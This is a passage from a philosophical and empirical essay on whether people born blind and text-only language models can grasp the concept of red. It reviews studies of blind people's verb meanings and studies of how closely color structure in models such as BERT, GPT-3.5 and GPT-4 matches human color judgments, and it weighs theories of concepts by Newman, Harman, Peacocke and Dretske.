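Bao and Hasson first trimmed the larger selection to the size of the smaller, so the overlap is the share of members in common. For light verbs, the blind and sighted selections overlapped at .89. The groups appeared to differ on how seeing relates to knowing. The selections for verbs of seeing and verbs of gaining knowledge, such as "learn" and "discover", overlapped at .42 in sighted people but only .04 in blind people. They take this to suggest that sighted people's verbs of knowing have a stronger visual component.

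The sizes of the selections can account for this contrast, so it need not mean that blind people connect seeing with knowing less closely. For verbs of knowing, the method kept 126 of the 300 numbers for sighted people and 25 for blind people. Two random selections of 126 from 300 share 42 percent of their members on average, exactly the overlap in the sighted group, and two random selections of 25 share about 8 percent. The 4 percent overlap in the blind group is one shared number, where chance would give two. Chance cannot explain the result for light verbs, where it would give an overlap of only about 18 percent. In the original ratings, both groups also placed verbs of seeing closer to verbs of knowing than to verbs of touch.

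A difference in verbs of touch is harder to explain by the size of the selection, since the method kept 60 numbers for blind people and 59 for sighted people. Bao and Hasson used each selection to predict how other people had rated 534 words on attributes such as their connection with thinking. The blind group's selection predicted the thinking ratings better, which may mean that blind people associate touching more closely with thought than sighted people do.

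### Stories about seeing and hearing

According to simulation theory, people understand another person's experience by re-creating it in their own minds. If so, someone who has never seen should have only a fragmentary or metaphorical grasp of seeing. The main rival view is that people rely on an intuitive theory of how minds work, which they can learn partly from what others tell them.

Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, tested these views by scanning people's brains while they listened to short stories in which the main character learned something by seeing or by hearing. Scientific American's *A Blind Person Understands The Way A Sighted Friend “Sees” The World* gives an example in which Gladys comes home and either sees a friend's note on her door or hears a friend's phone message. Both kinds of story activated the regions people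 use for thinking about other minds, and did so equally in blind and sighted listeners.

That result left open the possibility that blind people understand "see" as just "perceive". Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, therefore reanalyzed the scans of 13 sighted people and nine people born blind, who had at most faint light perception. They compared the fine-grained pattern of activity in each region rather than the total. They split each person's scans into two halves and tested whether the pattern for stories about seeing in one half was more like the pattern for stories about seeing in the other half than the pattern for stories about hearing. This was true in one region, the right temporoparietal junction. On their similarity scale, stories of the same kind scored 1.1 in both groups, while stories of different kinds scored .95 in sighted people and .93 in blind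 people.

These differences are small and only just reached statistical significance within each group, but they are still evidence against the idea that blind people don't distinguish seeing from hearing. They are weaker evidence of how much blind people know about seeing, because listeners only had to judge how good or bad the character felt. Someone who knew only that seeing and hearing are different sources of information might give the same pattern of answers. Koster-Hale and colleagues acknowledge that no story depended on how vision works, such as how hard it is to recognize a face in the dark.

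### What could an observer know from there?

In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, Musz, Silverman and Bedny described an observer looking at or listening to another person, from nearby or far away, briefly or for a long time. Eighteen people born blind and 18 sighted people rated how likely the observer was to know things such as the person's age, hair color and eye color. Both groups thought that hair color is easier to make out than eye color, and that being close and having more time help.

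In judging what an observer could see, blind participants gave more weight to viewing time and sighted participants to distance. The blind participants' judgments about vision also varied more. Musz and colleagues conclude that people can learn which factors matter from conversation alone, but learn how much each one matters from experience. Blind participants may give more weight to time because they rely on touch, which reveals more the longer they explore an object and doesn't work from a distance. The study did not test this explanation. In *A formal model of intuitive theories of vision*, Keil, Wilson and Bedny started from the hypothesis that blind and sighted people share an intuitive theory of vision with three factors: distance, time, and the size of the feature.

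Blind children take longer to learn about minds in general. In one test reviewed by Bedny and Saxe, children heard a familiar song continue with the wrong phrase and had to say what a friend who heard the beginning would expect. Almost all sighted children answered correctly by age five, and blind children did so by six. Across 16 such tasks, the average delay was 19 months. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still found lower scores in totally blind children aged seven to ten.

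Blind adults seem to have caught up with sighted adults in reasoning about other people's minds. In *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, Sak-Wernicka (2015) tested 19 people who were blind by the age of five on 12 short dialogues. Half of the dialogues called for more advanced reasoning, such as working out what one person thinks about another's thoughts. The blind participants interpreted about six dialogues correctly, compared with 7.5 for 20 sighted people. But the sighted participants watched the dialogues on film while the blind participants only heard them, and Sak-Wernicka attributes the gap to this missing information rather than to weaker reasoning about minds.

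### Does "seeing" plus "red" make "seeing red"?

These studies give good reason to think that blind adults have a concept of seeing as a way of gaining knowledge at a distance, through the eyes rather than the ears. Blind adults also know a lot about red. Concepts ordinarily combine, so someone who can think that the dog is barking and that the neighbor is asleep can also think that the dog is asleep. A blind woman should therefore be able to think that her friend sees that the tomato is red. The blind participants who judged whether an observer could tell someone's hair color were having thoughts much like this.

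But seeing *that something is red* is not quite the same as seeing red. A color-blind driver can tell from fifty meters away that a traffic light is red because the top lamp is lit. He learns this through his eyes, yet he may not be seeing red as most drivers do. A woman with a reddish afterimage sees red, in the sense that matters to higher-order thought theory, but learns nothing about any red thing. A concept of gaining visual knowledge that something is red would therefore include the driver but not the woman.

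The difficulty comes from the word "red". In "I am seeing red", it helps describe a visual state rather than a surface. The state itself is not red, just as the memory of a loud party is not loud. It has a mental quality, the property that makes seeing red different from seeing green. Combining "seeing" and "red" does not specify how that quality is related to the color.

A person born blind can know that sighted people tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by looking, and infer that the two affect their vision differently. She can then think of seeing red as being in the kind of visual state that red things normally produce in sighted people. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, since a driver can know that a traffic light is red without being in that state, and someone with a red afterimage can be in it when nothing red is there. Something similar happens in hearing. Anyone who has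 had ringing in the ears knows what it is to be in a state much like hearing a tone when nothing is making a sound.

It is less certain whether blind people think of seeing red in this way. The woman who defined "notice" explained "dazzle" as making something so bright that "you can't see for a second", which describes an effect on the perceiver as well as a fact about the light. But the experiments concerned the meanings of verbs, the sources of people's beliefs, and what observers are likely to know. None of them used a case like the afterimage, in which someone sees red without learning that anything is red.

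Even if blind people have this concept, they can identify the state only by its usual cause, whereas sighted people can also identify it by being in it or remembering it. Bedny and colleagues quote Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman's remark that people easily report that orange is more like red than like blue, but can say nothing significant about the "unique subjective experience" of orange. If sighted people cannot describe this experience, blind people cannot have learned from them what it is like. Whether or not what blind people lack is a further concept, a blind woman could use the concept she has to think "I am seeing red", meaning that she is in the state that red things normally produce in sighted people, and she would ordinarily know that the thought is false.

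## How much of the structure of color do text-only models recover?

Since 2021, researchers have tested how much of the similarity structure of color language models can learn from text by comparing how the models represent color words with how colors look to sighted people. Each model's training data matters because some of the best-known results come from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text.

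### Comparing words with colors

Most of these studies describe colors in CIELAB, a system that gives every color three coordinates: L for lightness, a for its position from green to red, and b for its position from blue to yellow. The distance between two colors in CIELAB roughly matches how different they look. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, put the smallest difference people can notice under controlled conditions at about 2.3 units.

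Words get their positions from the model's vectors. The distance between two words is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. But these vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and CIELAB has three, so nobody can simply lay one map over the other. Representational similarity analysis avoids the problem by comparing only distances. The researcher makes one table of the distances between the colors and another of the distances between their names, and correlates the two:

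match = correlation of D_model(i, j) with D_color(i, j), over all pairs of colors i and j

Four colors, which form six pairs, are enough to show how this works. The CIELAB distances below are for the standard red, orange, yellow and blue of a computer screen, and the model's distances are invented.

| Pair | Distance in CIELAB | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| orange and yellow | 53 | .30 |
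| red and orange | 61 | .25 |
| red and yellow | 114 | .35 |
| red and blue | 176 | .20 |
| orange and blue | 199 | .50 |
| yellow and blue | 235 | .40 |

One common measure of correlation, Kendall's τ, takes every two rows and checks whether both columns put them in the same order. Six rows give 15 comparisons. Both columns make orange and yellow closer than red and yellow, so they agree on that one. They disagree about whether red is closer to orange or to blue. In all they agree on 10 comparisons and disagree on 5:

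τ = (10 − 5) / 15 = .33

Perfect agreement gives a correlation of 1, and chance gives about 0. The invented model scores well above chance even though it puts red closer to blue than to any other color, so a model can have a positive correlation and still make serious mistakes.

A second method, linear mapping, tests whether a simple formula can turn a word's vector **v** into its color. The researcher looks for a table of weights W such that

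(L, a, b) ≈ **v** · W

and then tries the weights on colors that played no part in choosing them. A word's vector also reflects its grammar, how common it is and much else. Representational similarity analysis uses the whole vector, so this other information can drown out the color. Linear mapping can pick out the part that concerns color, but with so many weights to adjust, it can also find patterns that are not really there.

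### Tests that use only color words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) applied both methods to three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. From a survey in which 51 people had each named 330 color chips, they kept the 18 most common names, including "red", "blue", "turquoise" and "maroon". They placed each name at the average position of the chips people had given that name. To get comparable vectors, they put every name into the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red".

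BERT's best score was a τ of .24, which means it agreed with CIELAB on about 62 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by chance. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colors. Smaller versions of BERT did worse, and the smallest scored only .08. But fastText, a much simpler system that gives each word one fixed vector, scored .23, so most of what BERT recovered was available from cruder word statistics. Statistics of this kind also predict blind people's ratings of colors as hot or cold.

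The match was also coarse. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbors of violet included purple, lavender and pink, while olive and black were far away, but the two orderings did not consistently agree within these groups. Color words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well than others, as one would expect, since such phrases carry little information about how things look.

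Linear mapping gave far higher scores than representational similarity analysis. Abdou and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the chips' positions the mapping explained, then subtracted what it explained after they shuffled the chips. BERT scored .76 and ELECTRA .78, but simple counts of neighboring words scored .70 to .72. The design of the test may explain why all these scores were so high. Each chip's vector was an average of the vectors of the names people had given it, so a chip in the test shared its names with chips already used to fit the mapping. A mapping fitted to some green chips can place another green chip, and it could probably do so even if the vector for "green" were arbitrary. The lower scores from representational similarity analysis are therefore better evidence of how much color structure the models recover.

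Eighteen words is also a small sample. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, tested the text-only models BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on 953,522 colors from a website where anyone can name a color. The names include "NYC Taxis", "Froggy Happiness" and "True Form of Sadness". The match between names and colors was low overall and fell further as the names became more subjective. The researchers suggest that a model may need grounding in perception to handle language like this. But a sighted person would probably also fail to pick the right color for "True Form of Sadness", since a single user of the website chose it. Without scores for people on the same task, we can learn little from the drop about what vision contributes.

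The same models did better at comparing colors. After seeing some completed examples, a model was given two names, such as "rotten meat red" and "ripe red pepper", and had to fill in the blank in "the first is ... than the second". The right answer for this pair was "darker". The models often ranked the right word first out of 81 possible comparatives, even for subjective names. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models had learned some structure from language but could not convert it into positions in color space. Some of the models' success may have come from guessing, because a few comparatives, such as "darker" and "lighter", are probably right more often than the others.

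Leading models are now commonly trained on images as well as text, so recent tests of text-only models mostly use smaller ones whose internals researchers can inspect. A language model revises each token's vector in a series of layers. Loyola and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors at every layer with CIELAB in five text-only models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and in PaliGemma2, which was also trained on images. Their measure, centered kernel alignment, compares two tables of similarities and gives 1 for a perfect match. In samples of 122 English color descriptions, the text-only models' scores peaked at between .20 and .26, nearly always in the first few layers, and fell to between .08 and .17 by the last layer.

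Descriptions with a basic color word, such as "bright red", matched three to four times better than those without one, such as "dull teal". The researchers conclude that the models' arrangement of colors is partly shared across languages but only weakly perceptual.

Even this weak match may overstate what the models had learned about color. The researchers represented each description by the average of its tokens' vectors. Descriptions that share a word, such as "dark green" and "light green", would have fairly similar averages even if the vector for the shared word were arbitrary, and they usually name similar colors. This could explain much of the advantage of basic color words. It would also explain why three of the five text-only models matched best before any layer had processed the words.

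The decline toward the last layer is weak evidence that the model loses the color structure. The last layers prepare the choice of the next token, so the structure may fade there and still be available to the model. Loyola and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell warm colors from cool ones using Mistral's vectors. Its accuracy was 96.7 percent at the sixth layer and lower at later ones. But a classifier could do this mostly by learning which words go with warm colors.

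### Sensory ratings and metaphors

Besides knowing how red relates to other colors, people know that it is seen rather than heard. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered general properties, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much one experiences the thing through a particular sense, and five covered actions with a particular part of the body. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, were text-only, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

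The researchers checked whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's as closely as two people's ratings resembled each other. GPT-3.5 met this standard on four of the seven general scales and PaLM on two. Neither met it on any of the 11 scales for senses and actions. GPT-4 met it on all seven general scales, four of the six sense scales and two of the five action scales.

It is unclear whether training on images explains why GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that ratings of how much one experiences things by sight correlated with people's at .27 for GPT-3.5 and .76 for GPT-4. The published study adds that GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. But Gemini, which was also trained on images, met the human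 standard on none of the 11 scales for senses and actions. The models also differ in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of visual training. GPT-3.5 may also be a poor representative of text-only models. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), it was the only model whose ratings did not generally follow the human pattern.

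These ratings are better evidence of what a model has learned about the senses, particularly sight, than of its concept of red. A model could place red correctly between orange and purple and still misjudge how much people experience red things by sight.

In 2025, Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung told text-only models to "see" what a caption describes, and found that the models' vectors then became more similar to those of a network trained on images. This suggests that a text-only model may have learned more about appearance than its vectors reflect by default. However, the study compared the models with another network, not with people's judgments of color.

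Also in 2025, Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues asked color-seeing adults, color-blind adults, painters and ChatGPT to match colors with abstract words such as "physics" and to explain color metaphors (reported in Neuroscience News, *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*). The color-blind and color-seeing adults gave very similar associations. ChatGPT's associations were consistent across attempts but differed considerably from people's. It also often failed to explain new metaphors, such as "the meeting made him burgundy", or to reverse its own associations when asked for "the opposite of green".

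The researchers treat ChatGPT as having learned only from language, but the news report does not name the version they used, and some versions were also trained on images. Most color-blind people see some colors, so the color-blind participants do not test what people can do without color experience. Painters were more likely than any other group to draw on experience when they explained new metaphors. This suggests that experience of color helps with such metaphors, but painters also talk and read about color more than most people do.

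### Does the match hold for each color?

Researchers can also ask a model how similar two colors are. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) did this for colors, pitch, loudness, taste, spoken consonants and the timbre of musical instruments. They specified each of 14 colors by its hex code, a string such as #FF0000 that sets how much red, green and blue light a screen emits. Each prompt included three pairs with people's ratings as examples. GPT-4's ratings of color similarity correlated with people's at .89 and formed a recognizable color wheel. Ratings from the two text-only models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, correlated with people's at more than .6.

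Marjieh and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lead to its richer training on text rather than to its training on images. Its correlations exceeded the other two models' average by .15 for color, but also by .16 for both pitch and taste, which images don't show. The human color ratings came from a classic study, so they could have been in the models' training data. The researchers used new data for pitch, however, and GPT-4's correlation was still .92.

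A correlation of .89 may reflect little more than knowing that reds resemble other reds and differ from blues. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a stricter test, unsupervised alignment. Representational similarity analysis assumes that "red" in one table corresponds to "red" in the other, whereas unsupervised alignment removes the labels and matches the colors from the distances alone.

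In the four-color example, CIELAB puts blue far from the other three colors. The model's column has no clear outlier that the method could match to blue without labels, because orange, yellow and blue have nearly the same average distance from the rest (.35, .35 and .37). The correct matching would fit hardly better than some wrong ones, even though the correlation was positive.

For larger tables, a computer searches for the matching that makes this sum as small as possible:

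Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² · Γ(i, k) · Γ(j, l)

D and D′ are the two tables of distances, and Γ(i, k) is how strongly the method matches color i in the first table to color k in the second. If it matches i to k and j to l, i and j should be as far apart as k and l, and any difference adds to the sum. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times with different starting points and settings and kept the best result.

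They applied the method to 93 colors. The human ratings came from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 people with red-green color blindness, all of whom had looked at actual colors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received hex codes. The researchers also calculated distances directly from the codes, labeled RGB in the table, and from CIELAB. They compared each set of distances with those of the people with typical vision:

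| Compared with people with typical color vision | Correlation | Colors matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text and images) | .77 | 85 |
| CIELAB | .71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-only) | .62 | 11 |
| RGB | .60 | 5 |
| Color-blind people | .57 | 7 |

GPT-4 matched 85 colors correctly and CIELAB only 4, although their correlations are close. Chance would give one correct match. GPT-3.5 did better than chance, and many of its errors matched a color to a similar one. But only GPT-4, which was also trained on images, reproduced the human structure in fine detail. Images may not be the reason, since GPT-4 is also more capable in other ways. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes a later comparison of 16 networks, in which CLIP, trained on images with captions, gave the closest fine-grained match.

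The CIELAB result is a problem for most other studies, because they use CIELAB as the standard. If CIELAB cannot be matched to people's judgments color by color, a model's low score against it may be partly due to the standard rather than the model. GPT-4's ratings fitted those of people with typical vision far better than the color-blind participants' ratings did, even though those participants had seen colors all their lives. Here too, then, a close match is weak evidence of color experience.

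### Color codes in the training text

The hex codes raise a further doubt about what these models learned from language. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, point out that web pages contain such codes alongside ordinary prose. A page about a football club might describe its red shirts and also contain the exact code for that red in the browser's instructions for displaying the page. A model trained on both can connect the word with numbers that specify the color. This is still text, but it is nothing like what a blind person hears in conversation and is closer to the output of the speaking color meter in the tomato-packing plant.

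Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the association between each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice", and each of 71 colors, given as hex codes. Its ratings correlated with people's at .67 on average, though the correlation for individual concepts ranged from .08 to .93. When two groups of people rated the same concept, their ratings correlated at .93 on average. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so it is unclear from these results how much it learned from prose, from color codes and from pictures.

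Color codes may have taught the model about color during training, and when they appear in the question, the model may be able to answer by comparing digits. The second possibility is serious for GPT-3.5 because, in the study by Kawakita and colleagues, distances calculated directly from the codes correlated with people's judgments at .60, almost the same as GPT-3.5's .62. GPT-3.5 also had only a small advantage over this calculation in matching colors, with 11 correct compared with 5.

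The digits in the color codes cannot explain everything the models recover. Marjieh and colleagues also asked models to name 330 colors from their codes, in English and in Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue. GPT-4 divided the blues differently in the two languages, much as English and Russian speakers do, although the codes were the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's English names agreed with people's at .59, compared with .50 for GPT-3.5 and .39 for GPT-3. Two groups of people agreed with each other at about .73.

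Codes also complicate a result from Singh and Chopra (2026). In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, they prompted four text-only models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with colors specified by hex code and mapped the vectors at each layer. The early layers showed only fragments of order. A clear color circle appeared at an intermediate layer, then became distorted toward the final layers.

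Loyola and colleagues found the best match much earlier, often before the first layer. One would expect this difference, because the vector for "red" reflects the word's associations from the start, whereas a model has to process several tokens of a color code before it can relate them to a color. In Singh and Chopra's examples, the models' descriptions of #9B081A included "dark red" and "maroon". The circle may therefore reflect an ability to decode color codes, which the models could have learned from pages that list codes next to names. Singh and Chopra warn that a similar structure is not evidence of humanlike perception.

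Tests that use only words avoid the problem of comparing digits, but the training text may still have contained codes. The direct remedy would be to delete the codes and retrain the model, as van Paridon and Lupyan did with sentences that linked colors to words like "hot", but none of these studies did so. Some evidence suggests that ordinary prose is enough to recover part of the structure. The word vectors that best predicted ratings such as "red is hot" were trained on fiction, which is unlikely to contain many hex codes. But those ratings measure what colors are associated with, not how similar they are to one another.

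Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, controlled for memorized codes. They tested text-only models: four versions of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3. Each model received a prompt with 63 colors, each given as a name and three numbers for its red, green and blue light. The prompt included the main colors, such as red, green and blue, but most of the others came from one region, for example shades of red. The model then had to name a color from elsewhere, such as navy blue.

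To rule out memorization, the researchers repeated the test in "rotated" worlds. They turned the color space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gave every color name new numbers but kept the distances between colors the same, so a memorized list of codes would be useless. In a third version, they shuffled the names at random, which also destroyed the relations between colors.

GPT-3 gave the right name 23 percent of the time with the real colors, 21 percent in the rotated worlds and 11 percent with the shuffled names. When any of its top three answers could count as correct, the figures were 34, 36 and 13 percent. The GPT-2 models did much worse. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a system that only looked up stored pairs of codes and names could hardly have done as well in a rotated world as in the real one.

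A model could also have earned points by copying the name of the nearest example, because the scoring accepted "blue" for navy blue. Copying works in a rotated world, where nearby colors still have related names, but not when the names are shuffled. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Patel and Pavlick report the same pattern, at lower accuracy, when they accepted only the exact name. Under the stricter scoring, GPT-3 must have supplied names that were missing from the examples, using what it had learned about how named colors relate.

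GPT-3 matched names to the rotated colors about as well as to the real ones, whatever it had learned about those relations. It learned from the 63 examples which way round the colors went. Whether the relations alone could ever determine this is a separate question, and it matters for whether a model that knows only the relations has a concept of red.

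## Is knowing how the colors are related enough to have the concept of red?

Without examples that paired names with colors, GPT-3 would have had only the relations between colors, such as that orange lies between red and yellow and that violet is close to blue. People born blind know many of the same relations. Whether knowing them is enough to have the concept of red depends on what it takes to have a concept, and there are two main kinds of theory about this. According to inferential-role theories, a person has the concept of red if she reasons with it correctly and, on some versions, also applies it correctly to what she perceives. According to causal-informational theories, a concept is the concept of red because red things reliably cause people to use it, or because its use carries information about red things.

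### Reasoning with "red"

A theory that explains understanding by inference alone works well for the word "and". Anyone who can infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and can infer either one from the combined sentence, understands "and". They don't also have to connect the word to something in the world, because "and" doesn't name anything. For this reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models may learn the meaning of such words from text.

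Similar rules hold for "red". Whatever is red is colored, whatever is scarlet is red, and nothing is both red all over and green all over. People born blind can reason with these rules. The blind adults who rated color comparisons also had to work out that one purple thing can be redder than another. A text-only model usually produces the right conclusions too, so on this theory it also has the concept, if what it does counts as reasoning.

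Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended a view of this kind for language models in 2022. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and that text is enough to learn those relations. They point out that human concepts such as justice, prime number and quark are not directly grounded in perception either. These examples show that some concepts don't depend on perception, but red may be different, because most people decide whether something is red by looking.

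The theory also has to specify which inferences are part of a concept. If all of them are, a blind woman who doesn't know that bananas are yellow has a different concept of yellow from one who does, and so does a sighted child who has never come across a banana. Hardly any two people would share a concept. If only the general rules are included, the theory cannot distinguish red from green, because the three rules above remain true when we swap "red" with "green" and "scarlet" with "emerald". Adding the similarities between colors may not solve this problem.

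### Eight ways to arrange four hues

Put red at the top of a circle, yellow on the right, green at the bottom and blue on the left, and suppose that the spacing is perfectly even. If the radius is 1, neighboring hues are √2, or about 1.41, apart, and opposite hues are 2 apart. Now imagine someone who knows all these distances but not which hue goes where. She can put red in any of the four places. Green must then go opposite red, yellow can go in either of the two remaining places, and blue gets the last one:

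4 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 8

| Change | Top | Right | Bottom | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | red | yellow | green | blue |
| Quarter turn clockwise | blue | red | yellow | green |
| Half turn | green | blue | red | yellow |
| Three-quarter turn clockwise | yellow | green | blue | red |
| Yellow and blue swap | red | blue | green | yellow |
| Red and green swap | green | yellow | red | blue |
| Red swaps with yellow, green with blue | yellow | red | blue | green |
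| Red swaps with blue, yellow with green | blue | green | yellow | red |

Four hues can go in 24 orders. Sixteen of these get some distance wrong, because they put red next to green. The other eight, including the correct one, fit the distances equally well, so the distances are not enough to distinguish red from green, or even red from blue. A text-only model does not confuse the *words* "red" and "green", since it has a separate vector for each, but the distances do not determine which color each word stands for.

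Real colors are less symmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. On CIELAB's scale of lightness, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, the standard yellow of a computer screen has a lightness of 97 and the standard blue 32. Yellow also changes more than the other hues when it gets darker. Dark red and dark blue still look red and blue, but dark yellow looks brown or olive. Someone who knows that yellow is the lightest hue can rule out every arrangement that moves it. That leaves two, the correct one and the one in which red and green swap. The hues are also unevenly spaced. In CIELAB, the screen's yellow is 114 units from its red but only 66 from its green, so swapping red and green would get these distances wrong, which leaves only the correct arrangement.

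These asymmetries help explain how Kawakita and colleagues could match most colors in GPT-4's ratings to those in people's ratings using only the distances between colors. If color similarity were perfectly symmetrical, a rotated matching would have fit the distances as well as the right one. But the method mostly failed for the text-only GPT-3.5, so a model that learns only from text may recover the similarities too roughly for the asymmetries to identify the right matching.

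The asymmetries also come up in an older dispute about whether two people who sort and compare colors in exactly the same way could have inverted experiences, so that one person's experience of tomatoes is like the other's experience of limes. Sundström (2002) explains in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion* that such an inversion would have to change the qualities of people's color experiences without changing their structure. Skeptics have often used the asymmetries to argue that this is impossible.

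Links between colors and other things narrow the options further. Tomatoes and blood are red and grass is green, so anyone who swaps red and green must also swap tomatoes and grass. But people mow grass and slice tomatoes into salads, so the swap would have to extend to mowing and slicing too. With enough such links, only one arrangement may fit everything people say.

This comes close to solving the problem for a person born blind. She knows tomatoes by their taste and feel, and blood from cutting her finger, so she can think of red as the color they share. For a text-only model, "tomato" and "blood" are just more words related to "red" and to each other.

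### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that someone who knows *only* how things are related knows almost nothing about them. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had held that, beyond our own perceptions, we can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has any structure one likes, as long as there are the right number of them.

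We can give a cup, a key, a coin and a pen the same structure as the four evenly spaced hues. If we call the cup and the key, the key and the coin, the coin and the pen, and the pen and the cup "neighbors", and call the other pairs "opposites", the cup takes the place of red. Any four objects would do. The same method would work for the uneven circle of real colors, or for every word in the language. One could pair each word with a different grain of sand and count two grains as related whenever their words are. So, as Russell conceded, anyone who says only that *some* relation arranges things in this way has said little more than how many things there are.

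Yellow's lightness and the color of blood rule out the wrong arrangements, and so determine which place in the structure belongs to red. But Newman's objection remains, because these facts don't determine whether the structure consists of colors or grains of sand.

The relation between the grains is contrived, whereas similarity of color is real, but appealing to this difference adds something to the structure, namely what kind of relation it is. Requiring the relation to be natural is also not enough, because musical notes form a natural circle too, since going up the scale from C leads back to C.

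A person born blind can say what kind of relation holds among the colors. She knows what it is for two things to feel or sound alike, and that seeing is another way of finding out about things. So she can think of the color circle as an ordering of colors by how similar they look to sighted people. Newman's objection applies only to a thinker who knows nothing except structure, and it is a serious problem for the claim that a text-only model has the concept of red just because its vectors match the color circle. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who cite Newman, conclude that a structural match can help give a model's vectors their meaning only if the model also has the right causal and historical connections to the world.

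### Responding to what one sees

Some inferential-role theorists avoid the problem by treating responses to perception as part of a concept's role. Harman (1990), in *The intrinsic quality of experience*, does so while defending functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Critics had objected that a person blind from birth could know everything about what visual experience does without knowing what it is like to see red. Harman replies by distinguishing properties of an experience from properties of the object experienced. He thinks the blind person lacks a full grasp of the redness of tomatoes, rather than of some inner quality of experiences.

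Harman, quoted in Ball's *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009), says that a person has the full concept of red only if seeing something red naturally and immediately leads her to apply the concept. A blind person has no concept that works this way, so "the blind person lacks the full concept of something's being red."

Christopher Peacocke reaches a similar result in a different way. Defining "red" as "looks red to people with normal vision" is circular, because "looks red" already contains "red". As Smith explains in *Peacocke on red and red′*, Peacocke tries to avoid this circle with red′ ("red prime"), a property of visual experience. Roughly, an experience is red′ if it is of the kind that red things normally produce, and a person has the concept of red only if she is disposed to judge that a thing is red when it appears in a red′ part of her visual field. She needs to have red′ experiences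 but does not need a concept of them. A child who sorts red bricks without ever thinking about anyone's experiences can therefore still have the concept of red. The account excludes people born blind, who have no red′ experiences, and presumably text-only models.

Harman's claim is about the "full" concept of red, so one could agree that a blind person's concept lacks one of its usual uses and still hold that it is the concept of red. Ball argues that a person can have a concept even if her conception is vague or inaccurate, so a blind person could have the concept of red with only a thin conception of it.

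The requirement also seems wrong about people who lose their sight. A woman who goes blind at thirty no longer responds to seeing red things, but it is hard to believe that she loses the concept of red on the same day. Harman could reply that she would still respond correctly if her sight returned, whereas a woman born blind probably would not, at least at first, because she would have to learn which of the new appearances was red. This reply lets the woman who lost her sight keep the concept, but it makes whether each woman has the concept depend on an ability that neither can use while blind.

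It is also unclear why the response has to be to something *seen*. After years of practice, the woman in the packing plant might judge a tomato red without thinking when she hears "red" from her meter. Functionalists care about what a state does, so they should explain why it matters whether her judgment comes through her eyes or her ears. Peacocke can explain this, because he defines the concept of red partly by a property of visual experience. But someone who doubts that having the concept requires color experience has no reason to accept that definition.

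### Carrying information about red

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor based theories of concepts on relations of this kind. Aydede and Güzeldere apply these theories to color in *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*.

On Dretske's theory, a concept is about the most specific thing that its use carries information about. If someone recognizes a shape as an isosceles triangle, her thought also carries the information that it has three sides, because all triangles do. Dretske calls this less specific information "nested" in the other. As Aydede and Güzeldere set out his definition, a mental structure S is the concept of being F if, when a person applies it to a thing t:

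(a) S carries the information that t is F, and

(b) S carries no other information, that some r is G, in which the information that t is F is nested.

Condition (b) is meant to prevent a concept from being about an intermediate step between the thing and the thought. A robin makes a person think "robin" by way of her visual states, but so many different visual states can do this that the thought carries no information about any particular one. Red things, by contrast, normally lead to the thought "that is red" through one fairly uniform kind of visual state. The thought therefore carries information about that state, and carries information about a red tomato only through it. By Dretske's definition, the concept of red would then be about a visual state rather than the color of tomatoes.

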